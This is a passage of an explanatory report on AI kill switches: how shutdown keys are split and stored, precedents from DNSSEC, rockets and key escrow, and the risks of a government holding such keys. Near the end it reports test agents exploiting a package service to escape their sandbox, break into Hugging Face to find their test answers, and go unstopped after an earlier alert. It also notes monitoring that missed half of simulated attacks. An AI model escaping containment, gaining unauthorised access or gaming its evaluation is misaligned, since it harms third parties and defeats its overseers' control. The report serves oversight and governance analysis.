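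Permits can also fail to stop a system at all. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that someone might forge a licence to keep a chip running. A more ordinary danger is that people who must sign the same form every day will probably stop reading it, or write a program that signs it for them and goes on signing during an emergency. *The Law of Stop* adds that a permit's value depends on who decides whether to renew it and on what evidence. If the government renews it based on the operator's monitoring reports, its signature adds very little.

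### An independent third keyholder

With a third keyholder and a two-of-three rule, neither the government nor the operator can impose or veto a shutdown alone. The third holder might be a court-appointed expert or a safety institute with its own staff. This arrangement works well in the example only if the third holder is independent and available.

If the third holder always follows the government, the government effectively has two votes and the operator's key makes no difference. The error rates are then those of a single holder, 0.1 for missed shutdowns and 0.01 for wrongful ones. The same happens if the third holder always sides with the operator, which could easily occur if the operator pays its fees. If nobody can reach the third holder in an emergency, the other two must agree, and the chance of a missed shutdown rises to 0.19. A useful third holder would therefore need staff on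 duty day and night who understand the system and have their own information. Even then, getting a second vote takes time, which the formulas do not include.

A third keyholder would probably be more useful for restarts, when there is time to study the evidence. Either the government or the operator could stop the system alone, and any two of the three could restart it. In the original example, the chance of a missed shutdown would stay at 0.01, and no single party could keep a safe system off indefinitely. Mistaken stops would still happen about once in 50 years. The government would have to accept that the operator and the third holder could restart a system over its objections.

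## How shutdown credentials can be split and stored

A two-of-three rule is useful only if the machine that receives a command can verify that two keyholders agreed to it. Cryptographers solved most of this problem decades ago. It is harder to find people who will keep their keys safe, answer the phone at night and hand over properly when they leave.

### How a system recognises a genuine command

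The simplest shutdown credential is a password, but the user has to send it to the system, where an eavesdropper or a dishonest administrator can copy it. A private key is a very large secret number that the holder never has to send. The holder's computer uses the key and the exact text of a command, such as "stop job 4127", to calculate a digital signature. The receiving system checks the signature with a matching public key, which anyone may know. If anyone alters even one digit of the command, the check fails. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a chip that stores only a public key, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret to steal.

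A valid signature proves only that someone used the right key, not that this person had authority or acted freely.

To prevent copying, organisations keep important private keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign commands internally. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), someone who helps guard a central internet key explains that such a module can destroy its key automatically if it detects tampering. But anyone who can operate a module can make it sign a bad command, so a well-run module requires several people to unlock it.

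An attacker may not need the key if an old command still works. Suppose an operator signs a stop command during a drill in March and somebody records it. The signature is genuine, so sending the command again in April could stop the system a second time. One remedy is to give each command a serial number and have the system ignore any command whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. An expiry time also helps.

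Run permits can instead use a random number, called a nonce. In the *Embedded Off-Switches* design, each security circuit generates a nonce and accepts only a licence signed for it. These nonces are so long that a repeat is extremely unlikely, so old licences are useless. This works because the chip's owner wants the licence and will pass the nonce on. A serial number suits a stop command better, because the command should not depend on an answer from the system it is meant to stop.

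Theft and loss have opposite effects on the two kinds of key:

| | Key that signs stop commands | Key that signs run permits |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies it | The thief can stop the system | The thief can keep the system running after the authorities refuse a permit |
| The holders lose every copy | Nobody can send a valid stop command | The system stops when its last permit lapses, and nobody can restart it |

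### Splitting a secret into shares

Cutting a key in half is a poor way to share it, because someone with one half has only the other half left to guess, and the key can't be recovered if either half is lost. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method, based on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3, and calculates 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts:

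$$7+3(1)=10,\qquad 7+3(2)=13\equiv 2,\qquad 7+3(3)=16\equiv 5 \pmod{11}$$

The three holders receive the shares 10, 2 and 5. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, which nobody receives.

The first and third holders can recover the secret by combining their points, (1, 10) and (3, 5). Between these points, x rises by 2 and y changes by −5, which equals 6 modulo 11, so the slope is 6 ÷ 2 = 3. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, which is 10 − 3 = 7.

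A single holder learns nothing about the secret. The first holder's share of 10 fits a secret of 7 with a slope of 3, but it also fits a secret of 0 with a slope of 10, and each of the other nine possible secrets has a slope that fits too. Real systems use far larger numbers. To require more than two holders, they replace the line with a curve that takes more points to determine, such as a parabola for three holders.

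The basic method cannot detect a false share. If the third holder submits 6 instead of 5, the slope comes out as 9 and the secret as 1. The two holders then have a useless key during an emergency and cannot tell from the arithmetic who was at fault. Stronger versions let holders check each share before they use it.

A more serious problem is that the shares must be combined before the key can be used. One computer then briefly holds the complete key, and anyone who controls that computer can copy it and act alone from then on. This may be acceptable for a backup key that people use once and then replace, but it is a bad way to sign weekly stop commands or daily run permits, because each use is another chance to copy the key.

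### Signing without reassembling the key

With threshold signatures, the complete private key never has to exist in one place. Each holder's device uses its share of the key to calculate part of a signature, and enough of these parts combine into one ordinary signature.

A toy signature scheme with the same small numbers shows how this is possible. The signature is the command's number multiplied by the secret, modulo 11, so the signature for command 4 is 4 × 7 = 28, which reduces to 6. The first holder multiplies 4 by the share 10 and gets 7. The second multiplies 4 by the share 2 and gets 8. These two holders combine their results by doubling the first and subtracting the second: 2 × 7 − 8 = 6. This is the correct signature, and neither holder has calculated the secret. The toy scheme is not secure, since anyone could divide 6 by 4, modulo 11, to find the secret. Real schemes replace the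 multiplication with operations that nobody knows how to reverse in a practical amount of time.

A simpler alternative is for each holder to sign with a separate key and for the system to count the valid signatures. This records who agreed, which would help investigators after a wrongful shutdown. But every machine that receives commands needs an up-to-date list of keyholders. With a threshold signature, the machines store one public key, which can stay the same when the holders change.

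### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the answers, and the chain of signatures starts from one root key. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) sets out who must attend when anyone uses it. (IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, looks after the internet's central registries.)

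The key is kept in hardware modules that never connect to a network. An administrator and an internal witness must enter the secure room together, and two safe controllers open the safes. Three of seven "crypto officers", chosen from outside the organisations that run the root, then use physical keys to take smartcards out of deposit boxes, and the cards activate the module. A ceremony therefore takes at least seven people in four roles.

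The designers assumed that one trusted person in 20 is dishonest, and chose the groups so that the chance of a full set of conspirators is below one in a million. The officers alone would not meet that target, because there is about a 0.4% chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest. Much of the protection therefore comes from the safes and the room. The calculation ignores common-cause failures, such as bribes or threats to several people at once.

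IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) gives the PIN for every smartcard as 11223344. The policy is public, so nobody can be relying on the PIN for protection, and the resemblance to the Minuteman zeros is superficial.

Holding the cards does not make the officers legally responsible for the key. Public Technical Identifiers, a company that operates the key under a contract with its parent ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, is responsible for protecting the key, signing with it correctly and replacing it in an emergency. Five officers can prevent a ceremony by staying away, but they do not take over the company's duties. The practice statement assigns no share to a government and rules out key escrow.

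IANA (2026) reports sixteen consecutive audits of the root key without an exception. However, the arrangement would be far too slow for an emergency stop. Ceremonies usually take place four times a year, as IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* explains, and the current policy requires the organisation to be able to hold one at 30 days' notice.

A ceremony also serves the opposite purpose to a kill switch, since it allows something to continue. Participants approve the working keys that sign the root's contents for the next three months, and a different company, Verisign, uses those keys from day to day. If ceremonies stopped, the approvals would expire. The closest equivalents in AI are run permits and restart decisions. An AI operator could still use the two-level design for shutdowns, for example by having seven people meet every few months to approve a set of stop keys, which staff on duty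 could then use within minutes.

### Who could destroy a private rocket

American launch ranges long gave one government officer the power to destroy a company's rocket within seconds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System* describes the usual method, in which a person watches the rocket's path and triggers a destruct package if the rocket strays and endangers the public. On 28 October 2014, an Antares rocket built by Orbital Sciences failed moments after leaving a launch site in Virginia. A range safety officer triggered its flight termination system before it hit the ground, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Looks to Range of the Future 2028 Initiative*.

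The officer had the authority to give the order and also held the keys, and the company had no veto. Waiting for a second party would have been dangerous. Mobility Engineering's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable* puts the time for reading the data and deciding at only 2.5 seconds, and warns that deciding so quickly can lead to a rocket being destroyed needlessly.

The officer shares responsibility with the range and the launch company. According to Space Force guidance quoted by Defense Daily, the ranges have "public safety responsibilities". Under US law, the company that holds the launch licence is also responsible for public safety and must cover claims from third parties. A company can therefore have legal duties for a flight even though a government employee holds the switch.

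Since then, the ranges have been automating the decision to destroy a rocket. In February 2017, SpaceX flew the first rocket with an automatic termination system. Patrick Space Force Base's *New flight termination system improves launch tempo* explains that an onboard computer tracks the rocket's position and destroys the rocket if it leaves its course and cannot correct itself. Automation is also faster, cheaper and more convenient. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* reports a commander's estimate that a launch needs about 16 range systems with a human officer and about five with an automatic system.

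The ranges will support the older method only for existing test programmes, and only until 1 October 2030. Defense Daily reports that the Federal Aviation Administration has approved automatic systems for SpaceX, Rocket Lab and Virgin Orbit, so government officials now check the mechanism before the flight instead of pressing the button during it.

This precedent supports giving a government a shutdown credential when delay could kill bystanders and one person can see that something has gone wrong. AI systems rarely meet the second condition. Engineers can measure a rocket's position and set limits before launch on where it may go. Nobody has set such limits for a model, and Anthropic's monitoring missed half of its simulated attacks in every trial. An automatic switch that relied on such monitoring would often fail to trigger.

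Shutting down an AI model can also do more harm than destroying a rocket that has left its course. The rocket is usually lost already, while a model under suspicion may still be doing useful work for a hospital. Destroying the rocket ends the danger it poses in flight, but shutting down one copy of a model may leave another running elsewhere. The person guarding an AI kill switch has to be ready all year, whereas a range officer has to be alert only for the few minutes of a launch. An AI company can also run its model in private buildings around the world, while a rocket company comes to a government range and accepts its rules.

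### Chips that need a licence

Building run permits into the hardware can also remove the need for an officer to trigger a shutdown. In *Embedded Off-Switches*, each security circuit starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence adds a fixed amount, and each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the circuit stops its share of the work, such as routing data. The paper estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip.

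The public key that checks the licences is a permanent part of each circuit. This stops anyone from substituting another key, but makes a stolen licensing key very hard to replace. To limit the damage from a theft, the paper recommends using a different key for each batch of chips and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use one. It also recommends keeping backups in several places, because destroying every copy of a key would permanently disable its chips. Licences valid for some days would leave time to send new ones by satellite or courier if a network fails.

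*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more adaptable design, in which each AI chip is sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. A licence could require signatures from one, a majority or all of a group of governments.

As with other run permits, a chip stops when enough governments refuse to license it. If any one of five governments can license the chip, all five must refuse to stop it. Under majority rule, three must refuse, and if all five must sign, one refusal is enough. If a treaty let each member license chips alone, no member could stop another's chips, though the terms would sound generous to every member.

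An authority that can halt chips by withholding a signature has great power over their owners. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip without a licence could fall back to a list of permitted uses, which they compare to a bill of rights. The chip might still run in a small cluster, or run one approved model with particular safeguards. Wrongly refusing a licence would then do less harm. But nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction to the list, so a loophole might last as long as the chip.

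*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a limit on what the licensing authority can permit. Each licence gives a model a computing budget and an expiry date, but the chip has a built-in maximum that no licence can exceed, even if the authority is corrupt or frightened. The paper argues that whoever holds the signing key is the real governing authority, and mentions a group of representatives, a regulator or an escrow arrangement as possible holders.

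Some of the necessary parts are already on sale, including hardware security modules and AI chips with confidential computing, which encrypts data inside the hardware and lets the chip prove certain facts about what it is running. According to Petrie and colleagues, as of April 2025 confidential computing on graphics processors did not yet support work spread over several of them. Researchers had used the technology to build a prototype model test that keeps both the model and the questions secret, but it can only verify something about a model, not withhold permission to run it.

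Designs for chips that stop working without a multi-party licence are still only proposals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls the sealed modules "conceptual". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that security features on chips pose unsolved technical problems, partly because countries may not trust the suppliers. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their plan is feasible, but expect the first versions to compromise on security. A licence check in firmware, the basic software inside a chip, would be quicker to introduce because it could use existing security hardware, but an attacker might need to break only one component to defeat it.

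A finished design would not cover existing hardware either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. For the near future, operators will have to enforce licences mainly in their own software, as OpenAI does with Control Room.

### Keeping the keys usable

Any of these schemes can gradually stop working without anyone noticing. Keys should be changed from time to time, because the longer a key is kept, the more time thieves have to find it, and it may outlast the hardware that protects it. Changing a key can be slow. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) explains that the first change of the internet's root key, planned for October 2017, took place a year late because some computers appeared not to have the new key. The managers then planned to change the key every three years, but the pandemic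 disrupted the in-person ceremonies. In 2023 they made a new key but had to retire it because its hardware modules had reached the end of their supported life.

The next change finally came on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says the change went ahead as planned but that ICANN is assessing reports of affected systems. The old key stays in reserve until January 2027.

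A machine that misses a key update would reject genuine stop commands, and operators might not notice until an emergency. They should therefore keep the old key valid until they have tested the new one on every machine.

The people who hold credentials change more often than the keys do. IANA's ceremony list includes the replacement of one officer in October 2024 and two more in February 2025. When a holder leaves, the shares can be replaced without changing the key. In the small example, a new random slope of 5 would keep the secret at 7 but change the shares to 1, 6 and 0. The departing holder's old share would not work with any of the new ones. But two people who kept their old shares could still recover 7, so holders have to destroy them. After a suspected theft, it is safer to make a new key.

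IANA's policy requires everyone who holds a share of the backup key to prove once a year that they still have it. Shutdown keyholders need a tougher test, since a share is no help if its holder cannot use it quickly. They should sign real commands to a test system, sometimes at night and without warning. A stand-down drill can then check that the agents have stopped.

Round-the-clock cover is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so one desk needs just over four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Staffing all three desks under a two-of-three rule takes about 13 people. Staff could instead take signing devices home, which is cheaper, but the devices would be easier to steal there. Each institution can keep its share in a hardware module that several duty officers can use, so that access to the share does not depend on one person.

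The holders also need a plan in case they lose the key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) covers loss and theft. Under the practice statement, existing signatures would keep the root working for at least 33 days after the managers discovered a loss. The managers would have 48 hours to produce a new key, and the rest of the internet would get at least 30 days to install it. Encrypted backups make a total loss unlikely. The key that unlocks them is split into seven shares, and any five can rebuild it. This is stricter than the three-of-seven rule for ordinary use. The stricter rule makes it harder to steal the key secretly, but losing three shares would make the backups useless.

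If the holders of a stop key lose it, they don't have 33 days to recover. They need another way to stop the system immediately, such as a separate key for a broader shutdown, or named people at the data centre with standing permission to cut the power. They must guard this backup as carefully as the original key, because an attacker will use whichever is easier.

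## What can go wrong when the state holds a key

Every copy of a shutdown credential gives an attacker another place to look for it. If a government keeps a copy, the AI system's security depends on that government's computers and staff as well as the operator's. Several things could go wrong:

- a foreign intelligence service breaks into the agency and copies the key;
- an official with access sells the key, or uses it under threat or blackmail;
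- somebody poses as an official and persuades a keyholder or an operator to act;
- an official sends a genuine command by mistake, perhaps during a drill;
- nobody can use the key in a crisis, because its holders are absent or their network is down.

An unusable key leads to a missed shutdown, while the other failures lead to wrongful shutdowns. Officials lawfully in charge of a key could also misuse it on purpose, which secure storage cannot prevent.

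The longest relevant record concerns keys that decrypt messages rather than keys that shut down AI systems. Since the 1990s, governments have repeatedly asked for access to encrypted messages, and security researchers have studied what happens to the keys and systems that provide it.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. Dorothy Denning, one of the programme's outside reviewers, and Miles Smid, who managed it, describe in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994) how the government planned to guard the keys. Each chip had its own key, which the government split into two parts, each useless alone. One part went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to the Treasury Department.

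Each agency kept its parts on floppy disks in safes that took two people to open, and kept more copies at a backup site. Before police could decrypt a call, they had to send both agencies a certificate stating the legal authority for the wiretap, its duration and the chip concerned. Two officers from each agency then carried the disks to the police listening post in tamper-evident packages. A special computer combined the parts, and police had to erase the key by the end of the authorised wiretap.

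Four couriers with floppy disks would be far too slow for an AI emergency, and the designers wanted a faster system even for wiretaps. They wanted police to be decrypting calls within two hours of a valid request, so they planned to move the key parts from disks to workstations and send them electronically. Encryption would protect the parts in transit, but an attacker could then try to reach them without entering the building. An agency that had to stop an AI system within minutes would have even more reason to keep its key online.

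The safes that held Clipper's keys had little to do with its failure. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that AT&T was the only company to build a full product around the escrow system, a telephone attachment that cost over $1,000. By then, software could often encrypt messages for almost nothing, and criminals had no reason to choose a system that the government had said it could read. While there, Blaze also found that users could get the chip's encryption while denying police the key, although NIST replied that this took "substantial time and trouble". The government gave up on key escrow in 2000, under pressure from industry and the European Union.

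Denning and Smid wrote before the agencies had released any working key parts, so their account is poor evidence of how well two agencies would guard a shutdown credential. Later experience is evidence that a government can often get what it wants without a key. Blaze reports that police met encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never stopped them getting the evidence. Investigators could often find the unencrypted messages on somebody's computer.

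### Why fifteen security experts opposed government access

In 2015, the FBI and the British government renewed the demand for access to encrypted messages. In response, fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze, argued in the report *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) that such access would undo good security practice, make systems more complicated and create very attractive targets.

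They most wanted to protect forward secrecy, the practice of using a new key for each conversation and deleting it afterwards, so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. Escrow would require a long-lasting key that could unlock them all.

The 2015 paper "Keys Under Doormats" warns that complexity is a risk because each new feature can interact with others in ways nobody has foreseen. It gives the example of telephone switches built to meet government wiretapping rules. The US National Security Agency found security problems in every such switch submitted to it for testing.

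The third argument, that anyone who steals a master key can open everything, bears most directly on kill switches. Security engineers would normally keep such a key offline or split it among several holders, but Abelson and colleagues argue that the police demand for rapid access would make both precautions impractical. Clipper's designers planned to move its keys from safes to workstations, which supports the argument about offline storage, but they intended to keep the keys split.

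The report also describes two abuses of wiretapping systems. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the lawful-access function of a Vodafone switch in Greece to listen in on 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister. In Italy, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of about 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, apparently for money. The Italian case is a clearer warning about corrupt staff because it seems to have lasted ten years.

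### Break-ins at phone companies and government agencies

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US investigators link to the Chinese state, has since reached such systems on a large scale. It broke into at least nine American telecom companies and dozens abroad, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). At several of the American companies, it breached the "lawful intercept" systems that handle police wiretap requests. The FBI and CISA said in a joint statement that the hackers copied customers' call records and some information covered by court-ordered requests.

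The wiretap systems were only one of several targets, a senior FBI official said in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). The hackers would probably have attacked the phone companies even without those systems. But once inside, they could also look for clues about whom the United States was watching.

Those systems belonged to private companies, as did the ones in Greece and Italy. The cases therefore illustrate the risk of any powerful access point, including a kill switch that only the operator controls. They don't show that a government would guard a key worse than an operator would.

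A government agency holding a shutdown credential could be breached, as the FBI was in 2026. On 17 February, the bureau began investigating unusual activity in one of its surveillance systems. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that the intruders probably learned the numbers of people the bureau was monitoring. They got past the FBI's controls by using a commercial internet provider's infrastructure, according to a notice to Congress described in Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). Nobody has publicly confirmed a Chinese link. The system was unclassified, and a government would presumably protect a shutdown credential better. Still, the FBI is responsible for catching foreign spies and had strong reason to hide whom it was watching.

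In an earlier theft, thieves took records of background investigations from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), including the Social Security numbers of 21.5 million people. Investigators first thought that about 1.1 million of those people had also had their fingerprints stolen. In September, OPM (2015) raised that figure to about 5.6 million after finding more records in its archives. If an agency holding a shutdown credential couldn't tell exactly what a thief took, it would have to assume the credential was stolen too and replace it on every machine.

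The OPM theft also weakens the case for splitting a key between two agencies. Abelson and colleagues warn that the stolen details could help outsiders put pressure on government staff for years. A foreign service that wanted both shares could search the same records for a vulnerable person in each agency, so the two keyholders would be less independent than they look.

Someone can also impersonate an official by using secrets stolen from a third party. In 2011, attackers stole secret starting values from the security company RSA, whose hardware tokens help verify people's identities when they log in. An operator that used such tokens to recognise government officials could have been deceived even if the agency and its staff had done nothing wrong.

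### How a stolen shutdown key differs

The argument about forward secrecy hardly applies to kill switches, because a stolen stop key does not reveal the model's weights or its users' conversations. The thief can only interrupt a service, and only until the operator replaces the key. With an escrowed decryption key, a thief can read secrets, possibly including messages recorded years earlier, and nobody can make them secret again.

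The complexity argument is also weaker for a shutdown power. *Keys Under Doormats* imagined thousands of police forces making requests to companies all over the world. A shutdown power might belong to one agency, cover a few dozen operators and go unused for years. Wiretaps also have to work in secret, which makes them hard to test, whereas an operator can rehearse a shutdown openly.

A spy can start using a stolen decryption key at once and read messages quietly every day, but customers would notice a stopped model almost immediately, and the operator would then replace the stop key. Someone who steals a stop key therefore has good reason to wait and use it once, when a shutdown would do the most harm, so years without a wrongful shutdown would not prove that the key was safe.

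### When an interruption would be grave

Smart electricity meters, which let an energy company cut off a customer remotely, are a close parallel. *Who controls the off switch?*, a 2010 paper by Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, describes a worst case in which an attacker takes over the central control system and tells tens of millions of meters to cut the power. The attacker then changes the meters' cryptographic keys so that the company can't switch the power back on. Some homes have no power for weeks. People die of cold, from failed medical equipment, or by electrocution when they try to bypass their meters.

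Nobody had carried out such an attack, but the scenario shows why recovery matters. A blackout that is a nuisance in most homes after an hour can kill if it lasts several weeks. A stop credential for an AI system should therefore not be able to change keys or delete weights. If a restart needs the government's consent, the rules should quickly waive that requirement when the government says it never sent the stop command. Otherwise someone who stole the credential could stop the system in seconds and leave officials and the operator arguing for days about whether to restart it.

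In June, most of Anthropic's customers could switch to an older model. But a hospital that relied on one model to check prescriptions might not have enough pharmacists to do the work by hand if that model were shut down, and patients could be harmed within hours. The risk grows as staff lose practice or leave.

Cyber defence is especially vulnerable because an attacker can choose when to strike. If banks and power companies used the same model to detect intrusions, a hostile state could stop it an hour before attacking them, while running its own hacking tools on a different model. Armed forces that depended on a single model for intelligence or supplies would have the same problem at the start of a war, when nobody has time to install a replacement.

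If an agency kept the stop keys of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same vault, a single break-in could take all their models offline. A customer who had paid for a second supplier as a precaution could lose both at once. A measure meant to improve safety would have created a new source of common-cause failure. Anderson makes a related point about Britain, where three makes of meter and six energy companies would produce 18 combinations. He suggests that this variety might limit how far an error or attack could spread.

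### Nvidia's objection to switches in chips

The dispute over government access has extended to hardware. In 2025, a US lawmaker sought to stop AI chips from being smuggled to China by requiring them to verify their location and restricting when they could start up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that Nvidia denied the claim.

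Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published that August, argues that its chips should never have such features because a built-in switch would be a single point of failure and a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia says its chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI data centres, so a successful attack could do damage far beyond AI. It also cites Clipper as a warning. Nvidia rejects the comparison some people make between a chip's kill switch and the feature that lets someone erase a lost phone, saying that the phone feature is optional software controlled by the user, while a hardware switch would be permanent and controlled by someone else.

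Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese buyers, but its point about permanence is sound because a key built into a chip is hard to replace if it is stolen.

Supporters of chip-level controls have good answers to some of the other points. Nvidia's post is mainly about secret backdoors and remote controls that work without the user's consent, whereas owners would know about a licence required by law. A hacker who stole a licensing key could not turn chips off with it, because the key only permits chips to run. To stop the chips, the hacker would have to block renewals or destroy every copy of the key. Petrie and colleagues would let an unlicensed chip keep running for a list of permitted uses. Lawmakers could also limit the rule to the most powerful data-centre chips, which would exempt games consoles and probably most scanners.

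Nvidia's reply about phones helps the case for kill switches that operators hold themselves. If remote control is acceptable when the user holds it, an operator may reasonably have a switch for its own models, as OpenAI does with Control Room. The objection is strongest against giving the switch to someone else.

None of these answers would satisfy Chinese officials, who have more reason to fear the US government than a thief. Better protection for the key would still leave Washington in control. Other governments might demand their own keys, as Abelson and colleagues predicted for encrypted messages, and each extra key would make theft more likely. If ten governments each held a key that could stop a model on its own, and each key had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be almost 10%.

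### What the protections cost

There are several ways to make a state-held key less dangerous, but each makes a genuine shutdown slower or less certain.

| Measure | Helps most against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Split the key among several holders | One thief or one corrupt official | Too few holders may respond in time |
| Replace the key often | A thief who copies it and leaves | A failed replacement may leave no valid key |
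| Limit what each key can stop | One command disabling many services | A full shutdown needs several commands |
| Delay the effect and allow cancellation | Mistakes and forged commands | A dangerous system runs on during the delay |
| Give the state no key, only a secure way to send orders | Theft of a key from the state | The operator may refuse or be unable to act |

Splitting a key works best if the holders have little in common. The two agencies that held Clipper's split keys both belonged to the executive branch and drew staff from the same federal workforce. A court or an independent institute would make a better second holder.

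Replacing keys often does little against an intruder who stays in the network. CISA (2025) and its partners warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers try to keep long-term access to the networks they enter. If they remain inside an agency, they can steal each new key. Even a hardware security module might not stop them, since they could get it to sign a fraudulent command.

Key replacement also has to continue when the government's work is disrupted. The FBI intrusion happened during a budget dispute that had interrupted funding for the Department of Homeland Security. CISA, which is part of that department, would administer shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act. Emergency staff usually keep working during such disputes, but replacing a key that expired every day would depend on enough of them turning up. A run permit that needed the government's signature would be riskier still,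 because the AI system would stop if too few staff were there to sign it.

Limiting each key to one operator would prevent a single stolen key from disabling every company's models. The agency would have to store the keys separately, since a thief could otherwise take them all together. Limiting how quickly a key can shut down a model can also help. Suppose a model runs in ten data centres, and a key can stop one of them each hour. A thief could not cause a sudden nationwide outage, and the operator would have time to cancel the key. But if the model were dangerous, it would keep running in the last data centre for nine hours after the first one stopped.

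Limits can also slow recovery. Anderson suggests that if thieves steal one energy company's key, another company could take over its meters with the regulator's approval. The regulator's equipment might normally allow only a few thousand takeovers a day, so that a thief could not misuse the equipment on a large scale. At 4,000 a day, transferring four million customers would take nearly three years unless the regulator lifted the limit.

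Anderson recommends notifying customers about fourteen days before moving them to prepayment, so that an attack would become obvious before it took effect. Nobody could wait that long to stop a dangerous AI system, but the delay could increase with how much the command would stop. A command to suspend one account could work immediately, while a command to withdraw a model from everyone might wait ten minutes.

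If the operator can cancel the command for any reason during those ten minutes, it has a veto and the state's key gives little control. A better rule would let the operator pause the command only to check that it is genuine, and require it to comply once a second official confirms the command through another channel. This would catch a forged command or one sent by accident during a drill. The delay would also give any malicious user who noticed the warning ten minutes to copy files or do more damage.

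If the state holds no key, an agency signs its shutdown order digitally, and the operator's staff check the signature, call a known number to confirm, and use their own credential. An intruder at the agency could not steal a key but might still read confidential incident reports or forge an order. Staff who face huge fines for delay might obey a convincing forgery without calling to confirm, so the law should give them a few minutes to check without penalty.

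This arrangement gives up little certainty when the operator follows the law, as Anthropic's same-day compliance in June suggests, but more when the operator refuses. Anderson suggests keeping backup keys for meters in a bank vault, available only when the regulator applies to a court. A government could keep a shutdown credential the same way, offline and out of a hacker's reach. It would be useful against a company that had ignored an order for a day, but not against an agent that was already spreading. It would also need regular tests, like any other stop key.

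## Whether a shutdown order reaches the running system

An official can't use a shutdown key without knowing which system to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues list what the official must find out before giving an order: where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to check that the stop has worked. Nobody knew where the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had come from until a week after it ended.

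### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could attack software. The agents worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they could use Artifactory, a service that stores software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, they exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet on 8 July and then searched Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, for the answers to their test. On 11 July, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one small part of a server to having administrator access to several groups of servers. The intrusion lasted until 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the agents.

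Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI staff stopped the tests after an alert about strange activity inside the company's network. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called to warn Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

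Authorisation caused none of this delay, because OpenAI needed nobody's permission to stop its own tests. Even a slow approval process would have taken less than a week. In June, Anthropic's models were offline less than five hours after the Commerce Department's letter arrived. But even with keys to every major American model, the government would not have known on 16 July which key to use.

An agency with access to both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations might have found out sooner by comparing the companies' records. It could have made the connection as soon as the server's name appeared, though OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face first saw the name.

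OpenAI also passed up an earlier chance to stop the agents. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the same kind of cyber test and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI took the compromised version offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. An outside authority with a stricter threshold might have ordered a stop in June, but only if OpenAI had told it about the alert.

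The account of that alert comes only from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their independent review therefore covers neither the June decision nor the response after 19 July.

### Where the system runs

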